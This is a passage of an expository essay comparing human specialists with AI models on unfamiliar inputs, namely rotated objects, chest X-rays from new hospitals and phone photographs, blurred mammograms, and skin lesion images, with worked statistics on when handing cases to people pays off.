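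General-purpose models are harder to rank because faulty labels lower their scores the most. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 of the original categories. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, the strong classifier from the LAION-C comparison, stayed at 90%. When annotators rechecked pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels, they switched to its answer or added it about half the time. Evidently, even careful annotators with time to think had missed things that the model identified.

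### Familiar objects from odd angles

An object in an unusual position is a rare case in the sense used earlier, since the training data contain few such views. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used three-dimensional computer models of 51 everyday objects, including a cannon, a crib and a corkscrew, and turned each to 180 random angles. The objects were shown without a background, so that water, for example, could not help identify a canoe.

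The researchers used a neural network called EfficientNet to choose the pictures. The final set had 51 upright objects, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet had named correctly and 45 rotated ones that it had named incorrectly. Each picture came with two names, the right one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated as plausible, so guessing would score 50%.

Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise. Afterwards everyone saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took 2 seconds on average to answer. People were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects with no time limit, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 69.8% after 40. The table shows their lead over each model.

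| Model | Upright | Rotated | Human lead on rotated, unlimited time | Human lead, 150 ms | Human lead, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% | +31.8 | +21.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | +36.4 | +25.9 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | +14.1 | +3.6 | −15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | +1.2 | −9.3 | −27.9 |

All of the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, while people briefly shown a jellyfish tended to call it a lampshade. The researchers think that the networks relied on details, such as the stretcher's thin legs, and that people with little viewing time relied on overall shape.

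Almost half of the rotated pictures were chosen because EfficientNet had failed on them, so the 32-point gap overstates the human lead in practice. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet had named correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. In an earlier study, EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. Reweighting the two groups to match that rate puts the networks at about 76% and the human lead at about 23 points, which is still far above any break-even figure used so far.

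The two-name format has less predictable effects, because it helps a model that is guessing but also lets a person look again and consider whether the object could be a stretcher. Gemini's result is also in doubt because it may have trained on pictures of the computer models of the objects, which were freely available online.

Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o both date from 2024. Later tests of newer models have mostly measured a different ability, which is telling how something has been turned. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both recognised all three rotations for only 5 of 50 photographs. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on pairs of pictures in which an object had turned by 15 degrees, and the model named the right direction in only one condition. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), people averaged 81.8% on questions about rotation,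 while Phi-3.5-Vision, an open model from 2024, averaged 35.8%.

These results would matter for a robot that has to grasp a part the right way up. They are weak evidence about recognition, since a model can name an object without knowing which way it has turned, as Gemini 1.5 Flash apparently did. A more relevant 2025 study, *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that leading models did much better on the shapes of recognisable objects than on abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. The human lead may therefore last longer for unfamiliar things than for familiar things at odd angles.

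### What happens when people have less time

Cutting the viewing time to 150 milliseconds had no effect on people's accuracy with upright objects, which stayed at 98.0%, but lowered their accuracy with rotated objects by more than 10 points. This reduced the human lead over GPT-4o from well above the 5-point threshold to below it. If the same pattern holds for slower work, a manager who checks hurried reviewers on ordinary cases will miss the problem, because the errors will appear only on unusual ones.

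Ollikka and colleagues offer several explanations for the extra time. One is feedback between the brain's stages of vision, which starts after roughly 80 milliseconds and may help sort out a confusing view. With even more time, people can move their eyes and inspect the object's parts one by one. The results confirm that a limit close to the one in the distortion experiments holds people back, at least for rotated objects.

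No reviewer works at 150 milliseconds per case, though, and 2 seconds was enough for nearly perfect scores. A busy queue therefore doesn't threaten accuracy when reviewers only have to name a single object, but it can when the task takes longer, as in the ImageNet test. The typical picture there took 26 seconds, but a few took up to 40 minutes, and the typical labeller needed 36 hours for all 2,000, or about 65 seconds per picture. At $60 an hour, that is $1.08 per picture. If humans lead by 5 percentage points, handing over saves money only when an error costs more than about $22, not counting the cost of the two months of training.

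People had a smaller lead over FixRes on the pictures that took them longer. Shankar and colleagues separated out the pictures that typically took people a minute or less, which made up nearly three-quarters of the new set. On these, people averaged 98.5% and FixRes 92.3%. The totals imply that on the rest, people and FixRes each failed on roughly one picture in six, and people led by only about 2 points. A system that hands pictures to people could therefore stop sending them most of the slow ones and keep most of the benefit. Making people answer those pictures quickly would probably be worse, because their small lead took several minutes to achieve and they could easily fall behind if rushed.

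## Chest X-rays from another hospital and from phone cameras

Chest X-rays allow a comparison with trained specialists on a kind of novelty that hospitals regularly face, which is using a model built elsewhere. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight models trained on X-rays from Stanford's hospital, without adjusting them, on 420 X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It also tested them on phone photographs of 668 Stanford X-rays. The models' lead over the radiologists grew at NIH, whereas it should have shrunk if novelty favours people.

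Different groups built the eight models for CheXpert, a public competition that hides its test images from entrants. The researchers scored five findings: fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), fluid within them (edema), partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), air spaces filled with fluid or other material (consolidation) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

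Plain accuracy is misleading when most patients don't have the finding. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have fluid around the lungs, and a reader spots 15 of them but wrongly flags 10 of the other 80. The reader is right 85% of the time, but someone who answered "no" to every X-ray would be right 80% of the time. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes:

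MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of ill patients correctly flagged (15), *FN* the ill patients missed (5), *FP* the healthy patients wrongly flagged (10) and *TN* the healthy patients correctly cleared (70). The reader's MCC is (15 × 70 − 10 × 5)/√(25 × 20 × 80 × 75), or about 0.58. MCC is 1 for a perfect reader and about 0 for guessing. A difference in MCC can't be compared directly with the 5-point break-even advantage used earlier, because that advantage is a difference in error rates.

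### The result at NIH

On average, radiologists scored 0.568 on the Stanford X-rays and 0.537 on the NIH ones, while the models scored 0.570 and 0.578.

| Finding | Radiologists, Stanford | Models, Stanford | Models' lead, Stanford | Radiologists, NIH | Models, NIH | Models' lead, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.671 | 0.621 | −0.050 | 0.642 | 0.673 | +0.032 |
| Edema | 0.507 | 0.550 | +0.043 | 0.618 | 0.662 | +0.044 |
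| Atelectasis | 0.548 | 0.587 | +0.039 | 0.469 | 0.529 | +0.060 |
| Consolidation | 0.359 | 0.336 | −0.022 | 0.455 | 0.551 | +0.096 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.566 | 0.643 | +0.077 | 0.492 | 0.517 | +0.025 |
| Published average | 0.568 | 0.570 | +0.002 | 0.537 | 0.578 | +0.041 |

A hospital that sent every X-ray from an unfamiliar source to a radiologist would have handed over all 420 and got slightly worse answers. On the NIH X-rays, five of the eight models were significantly better than the radiologists on average, and none was significantly worse.

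The models' lead over the radiologists shrank only on cardiomegaly, where the models' score fell by 0.126 and the radiologists' fell by 0.074. The models were still slightly ahead, as in version C of the earlier example.

### How much the result can bear

The growth in the models' lead is less certain than the lead itself. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not test whether the increase from 0.002 at Stanford to 0.041 at NIH was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from their published intervals, the increase is 0.039, give or take about 0.04, so it could be zero. The published averages are also not plain means of the five findings, perhaps because the researchers pooled all the answers first. With plain means, the models' lead is 0.017 at Stanford and 0.051 at NIH, and the radiologists do no worse at NIH (0.535) than at Stanford (0.530).

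Different radiologists read the two sets. Three read the Stanford X-rays, while six board-certified radiologists and three residents read the NIH X-rays for an earlier study, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). If the Stanford readers were better than the NIH group, the models' lead would have grown even if the change of hospital had no effect on accuracy.

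The mix of cases differed too. The 2018 team had selected the NIH X-rays so that each finding appeared in at least 50 of them, according to the original labels. An invented example shows how much such a choice can matter. Neither the reader nor the model changes in skill between the last two columns:

| | Ill patients found | Healthy patients cleared | MCC if 20% are ill | MCC if 50% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
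| Reader | 75% | 87.5% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Model | 90% | 75% | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The reader leads by 0.04 at one hospital and trails by 0.03 at the other, a larger swing than in the real study. The NIH cases may also have been easier or harder to read, regardless of how many there were.

The decision to hand over, though, depends on who does better on the new X-rays, and at NIH the experts and the models judged the same images. The different readers at Stanford don't affect that comparison. A more serious problem is that Rajpurkar and colleagues don't explain how they chose the models' cut-offs, which set how high a model's score for each finding must be to count as "yes".

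*CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work with ten models, partly avoided the problem. It set each cut-off so that the models cleared the same share of healthy patients as the radiologists, then compared how many ill patients each group found on the same 420 X-rays.

| Finding | Found by radiologists | Found by models | Human advantage in share found |
|---|---|---|---|
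| Atelectasis | 64.6% | 75.0% | −10.4 points |
| Cardiomegaly | 48.5% | 61.7% | −13.2 points |
| Edema | 71.0% | 71.2% | −0.2 points |
| Pleural effusion | 76.1% | 80.6% | −4.5 points |
| Consolidation | 45.6% | 44.3% | +1.3 points |

Consolidation was the models' biggest success by MCC, but it is now the only finding on which they trail. Although the two versions tested different numbers of models, the choice of cut-off probably explains much of this reversal.

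Radiologists and AI raise the same number of false alarms, so the radiologists' advantage in error rate is the gap in the last column multiplied by the share of patients who have the finding. If one patient in five has consolidation, radiologists make about 0.3 fewer errors per 100 X-rays. With the costs used earlier, handing over is justified only if they make at least 5 fewer. On the other four findings, handing over would add errors.

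Choosing cut-offs that matched the radiologists' false alarms required NIH X-rays with known answers, so a hospital installing such a model would need its own labelled sample to do the same.

The test also left out emphysema and hiatal hernia, two findings on which radiologists clearly beat a model trained at NIH itself in the 2018 project. Hernia was the rarest of the 14 findings in that model's training data. Hard or rare cases may give specialists more of an advantage than a change of hospital does.

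The radiologists also didn't work as they normally would. They saw only a frontal view, at reduced resolution, with no patient history or earlier X-rays, and took about 34 seconds per image to check for 14 findings. The NIH scores therefore don't reflect any benefit radiologists get from a patient's records.

### A model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had given better reasons to distrust models on X-rays from hospitals they weren't trained on. It used 158,323 X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

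A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but only 0.815 at Indiana. Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The images showed which hospital they came from, partly through the metal markers that technicians place at the edge to indicate left and right. A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

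The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore exaggerates how much worse the network became at reading lungs. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, both below its 0.815 at Indiana. At Indiana it could no longer use a shortcut that worked only when patients from the other two hospitals were mixed.

To test whether the shortcut also did harm, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how they divided pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had the higher pneumonia rate.

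The study is good evidence that a model can fail for a reason that wouldn't affect a person. But no radiologists read the Indiana X-rays, so the study doesn't show how accurate they would have been.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better training sets had made newer models more reliable. Their models had also trained on X-rays from a single institution, so they had no differences between hospitals to exploit. Single-institution training can't fully explain the results, because Zech's single-hospital models also lost accuracy when moved between NIH and Mount Sinai, though not significantly at Indiana. Models can exploit differences between scanners within one hospital in a similar way. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards without error.

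It is easy to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, so a novelty detector might flag nearly every X-ray from a new hospital because of its markers or image processing. The *CheXternal* scores suggest that radiologists would read many of those X-rays no better than the model, in which case handing them over would achieve very little, even if the detector recognised the new source perfectly.

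### Photographs of X-rays

Clinicians sometimes photograph an X-ray with a phone to get a colleague's opinion. A model that could read these photos would be useful in clinics without connected digital systems. For *CheXternal*, a physician photographed the Stanford test X-rays on an ordinary computer monitor, spending at most 5 seconds on each. Some photos had glare, a slight tilt or the wavy patterns that appear in photos of screens.

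All eight models did significantly worse on photographs of the X-rays. Their average MCC fell from 0.570 to 0.534, and three were now significantly worse than the radiologists, who scored 0.568. The other five did not differ significantly from the radiologists. The radiologists' largest lead was 0.099, on pleural effusion, where they had already led by 0.050 on the original X-rays.

The radiologists read the original X-rays, and nobody measured how well they read the photographs, so their modest lead may not support handing photographs to a person. If glare and blur lowered their score by just 0.035, their average lead would disappear.

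A clinic is unlikely to have to choose between a radiologist reading the original image and a model reading a photograph of it. If the clinic has the original, it can give it to the model too, and the model's average score returns to 0.570. If only the photograph exists, the radiologist must read that as well, and the study has no score for radiologists reading photographs.

Even the measured gap differs between versions of the photograph test. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version, put the radiologists' lead at only 0.009. The average AUCs were the same in both versions, so the models' underlying scores had probably not changed. The gap most likely differs because the two versions chose different cut-offs or averaged the results differently.

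### Newer systems

The *CheXternal* models date from 2019, but larger tests since then confirm that a change of hospital can still hurt performance. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published models on 12 collections from six countries. When set to catch 95% of ill patients, the best model cleared about 37% of healthy ones. For three leading models, the share of healthy patients cleared was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on hospital collections that none of them had seen than on public ones. Some of that gap may reflect different patients and labelling rules, and a radiologist might also have found the hospital collections harder.

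Other systems seem to lose less accuracy at new hospitals. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system whose average AUC was 0.994 at its home hospital and 0.970 across 13 hospitals. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a commercial product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, keeping the manufacturer's cut-off. They checked its answers against CT scans, a stricter standard than other radiologists' opinions of the same X-ray. It found 91% of visible fractures but only 64% of visible atelectasis. The atelectasis result isn't clearly a reason to call in a radiologist, since radiologists in the 2020 comparison found about 65% of atelectasis at NIH. The patients and standards differ too much to rank the two.

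*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested people and newer models on the same X-rays, but didn't compare a home hospital with an outside one. On 200 cases from a collection covering four US health systems, Google's MedGemma answered 83.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The best of three radiology residents answered 77.3%, which is 6.6 points lower before rounding. Residents are still in training, and experienced radiologists might have closed the gap. But they would have had to beat the best resident by more than 11 points to justify handing these cases over at the costs used earlier.

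## Blurred mammograms and mammograms from new populations

The test with phone photographs of chest X-rays did not establish how much poor image quality affects specialists. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, measured this for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. They blurred 720 screening exams from New York University (NYU) and showed them to ten radiologists and to neural networks trained on sharp exams. Blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting one kind of lesion, but only the networks got worse at detecting another kind.

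Each exam had at least four images, with two views of each breast, and the radiologists judged whether each breast had cancer. Each exam had nine versions, one sharp and eight blurred to different degrees. Each radiologist saw every exam only once, in a randomly chosen version, because they might have remembered it from an earlier viewing. Five networks evaluated all nine versions of all 720 exams. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer.

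### What the filter removes

The researchers used low-pass filtering, the same general method that blurred the photographs of everyday objects. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Long waves carry gradual changes in brightness, and short waves carry specks and sharp edges. If *D* is the number of waves per millimetre of breast and *D*₀ is the filter's cut-off, the filter multiplies the strength of each pattern by

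*M* = exp(−*D*² / 2*D*₀²)

A pattern exactly at the cut-off keeps 61% of its strength. With a cut-off of one wave per millimetre, waves 2 mm long keep 88% and waves 0.5 mm long keep 14%. The study's cut-offs ranged from wavelengths of 0.17 mm to 4 mm. Earlier work had found that radiologists begin to notice blur at about 0.4 mm, and excluding the three settings below that does not change the study's conclusions.

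Fine detail matters more for some lesions than for others. Microcalcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft tissue lesions include masses, dense areas in only one breast, and tissue that looks pulled out of shape. Blur softens the borders of soft tissue lesions but preserves much of their overall brightness.

### Estimating the readings that nobody made

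Ten radiologists spread over nine strengths gave only about one reading of each exam at each strength. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to estimate the missing ones. It gives the probability that reader *r* calls case *n* malignant at blur strength *s* as

*p* = σ(*b* + *μ*ₙ + *γ*ₛ + *ν*ᵣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term *b* is the general tendency to say "malignant" for that type of lesion, *μ*ₙ is how suspicious the case looks, *γ*ₛ is the effect of the blur, and *ν*ᵣ is the reader's own tendency to say "malignant". The model estimates *b*, *γ*ₛ and *ν*ᵣ separately for each type of lesion.

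As an invented example, suppose the terms for a sharp exam add up to 0.85, which gives a probability of 70%. If blur lowers the sum by 1, to −0.15, the probability drops to 46%. For a more cautious reader whose own term is 0.5 lower, the model predicts 34%, even if that reader never saw the exam with that much blur. The method assumes that a given blur changes the sum by the same amount for every reader, so it can't show whether some radiologists cope with blur better than others.

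The researchers then measured class separability, which is how far apart the predictions for malignant and non-malignant breasts lie. For yes-or-no answers, it is the share of malignant breasts that a reader flags minus the share of non-malignant breasts that the reader flags. A reader who flags 80% of malignant breasts and 10% of non-malignant ones scores 0.7, and one who guesses scores about 0.

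### Specks and soft tissue

For microcalcifications, the radiologists' separability fell steadily over the milder blurs and then levelled off, while the networks' held steady at first and then fell through the strongest settings. If both had started at the same level, handing mildly blurred cases to the radiologists would have added errors, and any benefit would have come only at stronger blur.

For soft tissue lesions, the networks' separability fell and the radiologists' hardly changed. Novelty-triggered deferral depends on this pattern, but the radiologists' result comes from a small sample. The researchers analysed only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. Ten radiologists read each lesion once, at one of nine blur strengths, which gives about 33 readings per strength. By a rough calculation, the share of cancers found in 33 readings is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way,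 so a real drop of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. A very large drop is unlikely because the result was steady across several strengths.

In 120 of the exams, seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image of the breasts they judged malignant. To find out which parts of the images the networks relied on, the researchers then blurred only those regions, only the rest of the image, or everything. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the rest of the image reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the marked regions reduced it less. Much of the fine detail the networks relied on was therefore in places the radiologists had not marked.

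That detail could still be medically useful. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, called it "spurious" because radiologists managed without it, but a clue can be informative without being necessary. They dropped the word in the 2022 version. In the earlier version, they also proposed that the networks relied on the borders of lesions, which dense breast tissue often hides. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the marked regions, since a lesion's border should usually lie in or near the region a radiologist marks.

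Networks retrained on images with the same blur as the test images separated malignant from non-malignant soft tissue cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The blurred images evidently still contained enough information, which the original networks had not learned to use. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only slightly, which suggests that the blur had destroyed information the networks needed. Even so, the retrained networks withstood blur better than the radiologists on microcalcifications and about equally well on soft tissue lesions. As with the distorted photographs, retraining the model for a known fault may work better than handing the images to experts.

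### How pooling hides the difference

When Makino and colleagues combined the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. They describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses once someone combines them. An invented example with 100 cancers, half of each type, shows how this can mislead a designer:

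| Cancers found | Radiologist, sharp | Radiologist, blurred | Network, sharp | Network, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microcalcifications | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 soft tissue lesions | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| All 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The network and the radiologist each find 60 cancers in the blurred exams (bottom row), but together they would find 70 if the network judged the microcalcifications and the radiologist judged the soft tissue lesions. A blur score could not divide the cases this way, because both types of lesion would be equally blurred. The system would have to estimate the type of lesion before assigning the case, which it could not do for a cancer it had failed to detect.

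### Who read the blurred exams better

Makino and colleagues measured how sensitive people and networks are to blur by comparing each group's performance on blurred images with its own performance on sharp ones. They did not compare the two groups' scores directly because they could not test them under the same conditions. The result therefore doesn't establish which group was more accurate at any particular level of blur.

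*Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019) provides a rough baseline. In that earlier experiment, 14 readers judged the same 720 exams without blur, and the network was as accurate as experienced radiologists. Makino's team used that network design and a newer, better one, and reached the same conclusions with both. If radiologists and networks are also equally accurate on soft tissue lesions without blur, radiologists should be more accurate once the images are blurred. But equal overall accuracy could hide a difference on soft tissue lesions, just as pooling hid one in the blur results, and nobody has shown that the radiologists' advantage reaches a break-even figure.

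Wu and colleagues also found that, at least on sharp exams, averaging a radiologist's estimate with the network's was more accurate than using either alone. However, averaging saves radiologists no reading time.

### Two models in new populations

A sharp mammogram can still be new to a model if it comes from another country or a different mix of patients. Two large tests on such mammograms reached opposite results. Both compared the model with radiologists' original decisions in practice and checked both against later cancer diagnoses.

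McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a system on British and American mammograms. The main version was trained on data from both countries. Its false alarm rate among healthy women was 5.7 percentage points lower than the American radiologists', and the share of cancers it missed was 9.4 points lower. The researchers then trained a version on British data alone and tested it on the American exams. Its false alarm rate was still 3.5 points lower than the radiologists', and its miss rate was 8.1 points lower. Leaving out the American training data therefore reduced the system's lead by only about 2 points on false alarms and 1 point on missed cancers.

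Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, tested an ensemble of the winning algorithms from a public competition, the DREAM Challenge. Its 11 models were all trained on exams of mostly White women from Kaiser Permanente in Washington state. The researchers ran the ensemble unchanged on 37,317 exams from a more diverse population at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and weighted the results to represent the full group of roughly 122,000 exams.

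| | British-trained system on American exams | DREAM ensemble at UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by radiologists | about 48% | 82.6% |
| Cancers found by the model | about 56% | 54.7% |
| Healthy women cleared by radiologists | about 81% | 93.0% |
| Healthy women cleared by the model | about 84% | 69.7% |
| Cancer counts if diagnosed within | 27 months | 12 months |

The two UCLA figures for the model come from different cut-offs. The model found 54.7% of cancers when set to clear as many healthy women as the radiologists did. When set to find as many cancers as they did, it cleared 69.7% of healthy women and wrongly flagged the other 30% or so, compared with 7% for the radiologists. The human advantage was therefore about 23 percentage points, far above the 5 points needed to justify handing exams over at the costs used earlier. On the American exams in the McKinney study, the model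 did better than the radiologists, so handing those exams to radiologists would have added both false alarms and missed cancers.

### Why the results point in different directions

This is largely because the models were not equally good to begin with. McKinney's system already had a small lead in Britain, where its false-alarm rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the first of the two people who normally read each mammogram, and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 points lower. The DREAM algorithms were far behind radiologists even on exams from the organisation that supplied their training data. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) found that the best single algorithm cleared 66.2% of healthy women there when it matched the radiologists' sensitivity, while the radiologists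 cleared 90.5%. At UCLA, the best single algorithm cleared 65.1% and the radiologists 93.0%.

Radiologists led the best algorithm by about 24 points in Washington and 28 at UCLA, so most of their lead at UCLA was not due to the new population. The ensemble's AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia models, did fall from 0.90 in Washington to 0.85 at UCLA. But a hospital that handed over only the unfamiliar exams would still have made a mistake, because radiologists should have been reading the familiar ones too. The results for McKinney's system favour leaving both kinds of exam to the model, so in neither test does the better choice depend on whether the exam is new.

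The length of follow-up also affects the comparison. If a radiologist clears a woman whose cancer is found 20 months later, McKinney and colleagues count that as a miss and give credit to a model that flagged her, but Hsu's study doesn't count it as a miss. A longer period includes more cancers that were barely visible at the time of the mammogram, which probably explains part of the difference between the radiologists' 48% and 83%. It also favours a model that can detect faint early signs, while a short period favours the radiologist, because the decision to recall a woman leads to the tests that find her cancer.

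But this can't explain the ensemble's false alarms. Only 0.6% of the UCLA exams were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Even if a similar number of women had cancers that surfaced later, they would be only a small part of the 30% of healthy women the ensemble flagged.

### Women who had already had breast cancer

Hsu and colleagues found a much larger problem among women with a personal history of breast cancer. They also tested a second version of the ensemble, developed as part of the DREAM Challenge, that took the original radiologist's judgement into account. Overall, it found 81.3% of cancers and cleared 92.5% of women without cancer, no better than the radiologist alone. Among women with a history of the disease, it found 59.6% of cancers and cleared 80.3% of those without cancer, while the radiologists found 85.0% and cleared 94.5%.

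Most of the DREAM models were developed on public collections that usually excluded such women. Surgery to remove a tumour leaves scars that can look like cancer on a mammogram. Radiologists know about these scars and can check the patient's history, which fits the idea that understanding causes and having access to records help people handle novel cases. The figures are uncertain, since the interval around the 59.6% runs from 47% to 72%, and they describe the ensemble combined with a radiologist. But they suggest that adding the ensemble's opinion made a radiologist's judgement considerably worse for these women.

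A hospital can find these patients without a novelty score because their previous cancer is in the medical record. A simple rule could send all of their mammograms to a radiologist.

Dense breast tissue produced a different pattern, closer to version B of the earlier example. Radiologists found 85.7% of cancers in women without dense breasts and 68.5% in women with them. The combined system's figures were almost the same, at 85.3% and 68.0%. Some of that similarity is expected because the radiologist's judgement was one of the system's inputs. Still, the radiologists' own drop of 17 percentage points is reason enough not to assume that they can read difficult images well.

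### Other tests outside the home hospital

The choice of model also mattered in a European test of three commercial systems, cited by Hsu and colleagues, in which only one system outperformed human readers. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review of 30 tests on outside data, describes a test on 240 exams from the United States and the Netherlands that found no clear difference between the system and the radiologists.

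A newer British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, covered several centres and a diverse population. The AI found more cancers than the first human reader, and its specificity was no more than an allowed margin below the reader's. It also detected a quarter of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screenings or at the next one. In contrast to the UCLA results, the researchers found no systematic sign of harmful bias across patient groups.

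The AI did especially well on women attending their first screening, finding more cancers than radiologists with far fewer false alarms. Radiologists may have had more trouble because they normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and at a first screening there are none. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 screening sites, they adjusted its cut-off in stages and reported that it was difficult to put into practice despite the good results on past exams.

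## Skin lesions from new clinics and diseases absent from training

A photograph of a skin lesion can be new to a model because it comes from another clinic, is blurred, or shows a disease absent from the training data. Clinicians did better relative to the models on all three kinds of photograph than on familiar ones, but they clearly outperformed the best models only on the absent diseases, where dermatologists were still right only about a quarter of the time.

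### Images from unfamiliar clinics

Dermatologists examine suspicious lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that removes reflections from the skin. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of photographs taken this way and uses them in contests for algorithms. In *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (2019), Tschandl, Codella and colleagues compared entries from one contest with 511 readers, including dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners. The readers sorted sets of 30 images, drawn from a pool of 1,511, into seven categories. The 27 experts among them averaged 18.78 correct answers per set, and the three best algorithms averaged 25.43.

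The experts trailed those algorithms by 11.4%, but by only 3.6% on images from sources that had supplied no training data. The algorithms therefore lost about 8 points more than the experts did. The experts were still slightly behind, so handing those images over to them wasn't justified. The chest X-ray test supported the same conclusion, although the models' lead grew there.

The two percentages are hard to reconcile with the averages, which differ by 6.65 answers out of 30, or 22 percentage points. Both percentages are smaller than that, so the researchers probably used a different measure for the comparison by source. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

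Few clinics would have had one of the three best algorithms. Fryman (2019) reports in *Physicians Versus Machine-Learning Algorithms in Classifying Pigmented Skin Lesions* that the average algorithm beat the experts by just 0.79 answers per set. Because that lead was so narrow, a much smaller loss on unfamiliar images could have put the experts ahead.

In the 2019 contest, accuracy fell much further between two clinics that had both supplied training images. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants received 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona. The best algorithm then scored 82.0% on new images from Vienna and 58.8% on new images from Barcelona. (These scores average the share of right answers in each category, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.) The new Barcelona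 images were meant to be closer to everyday practice, with more varied and less tidy pictures. They also included diseases absent from training, but those diseases explain only part of the drop. Across all entries, the median score was 68% for Vienna, 49% for Barcelona without those diseases and 42% with them. A detector for unfamiliar clinics would have missed the problem, because the training set already included images from Barcelona.

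The algorithms also seem to have learned which camera or clinic went with which disease. On images from one source within the Vienna collection, the top 25 algorithms correctly identified 99% of moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think this reflects the different mix of moles and melanomas in each source. The pneumonia network that recognised the hospital had a similar fault.

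### Blurred photographs from patients

Patients take worse photographs than clinics do. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) collected 1,282 images from an internet melanoma community, where people post pictures of lesions that worry them. Six general physicians and Model Dermatology, an algorithm that can name 184 skin diseases, diagnosed every image. A separate part of the software classified 787 of the images as adequate and 495 as inadequate.

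| | Algorithm | Physicians | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right, adequate images | 43.2% | 35.8% | −7.4 points |
| First answer right, inadequate images | 32.9% | 38.4% | +5.5 points |
| Right answer among top three, adequate images | 71.3% | 52.7% | −18.6 points |
| Right answer among top three, inadequate images | 60.8% | 53.3% | −7.5 points |

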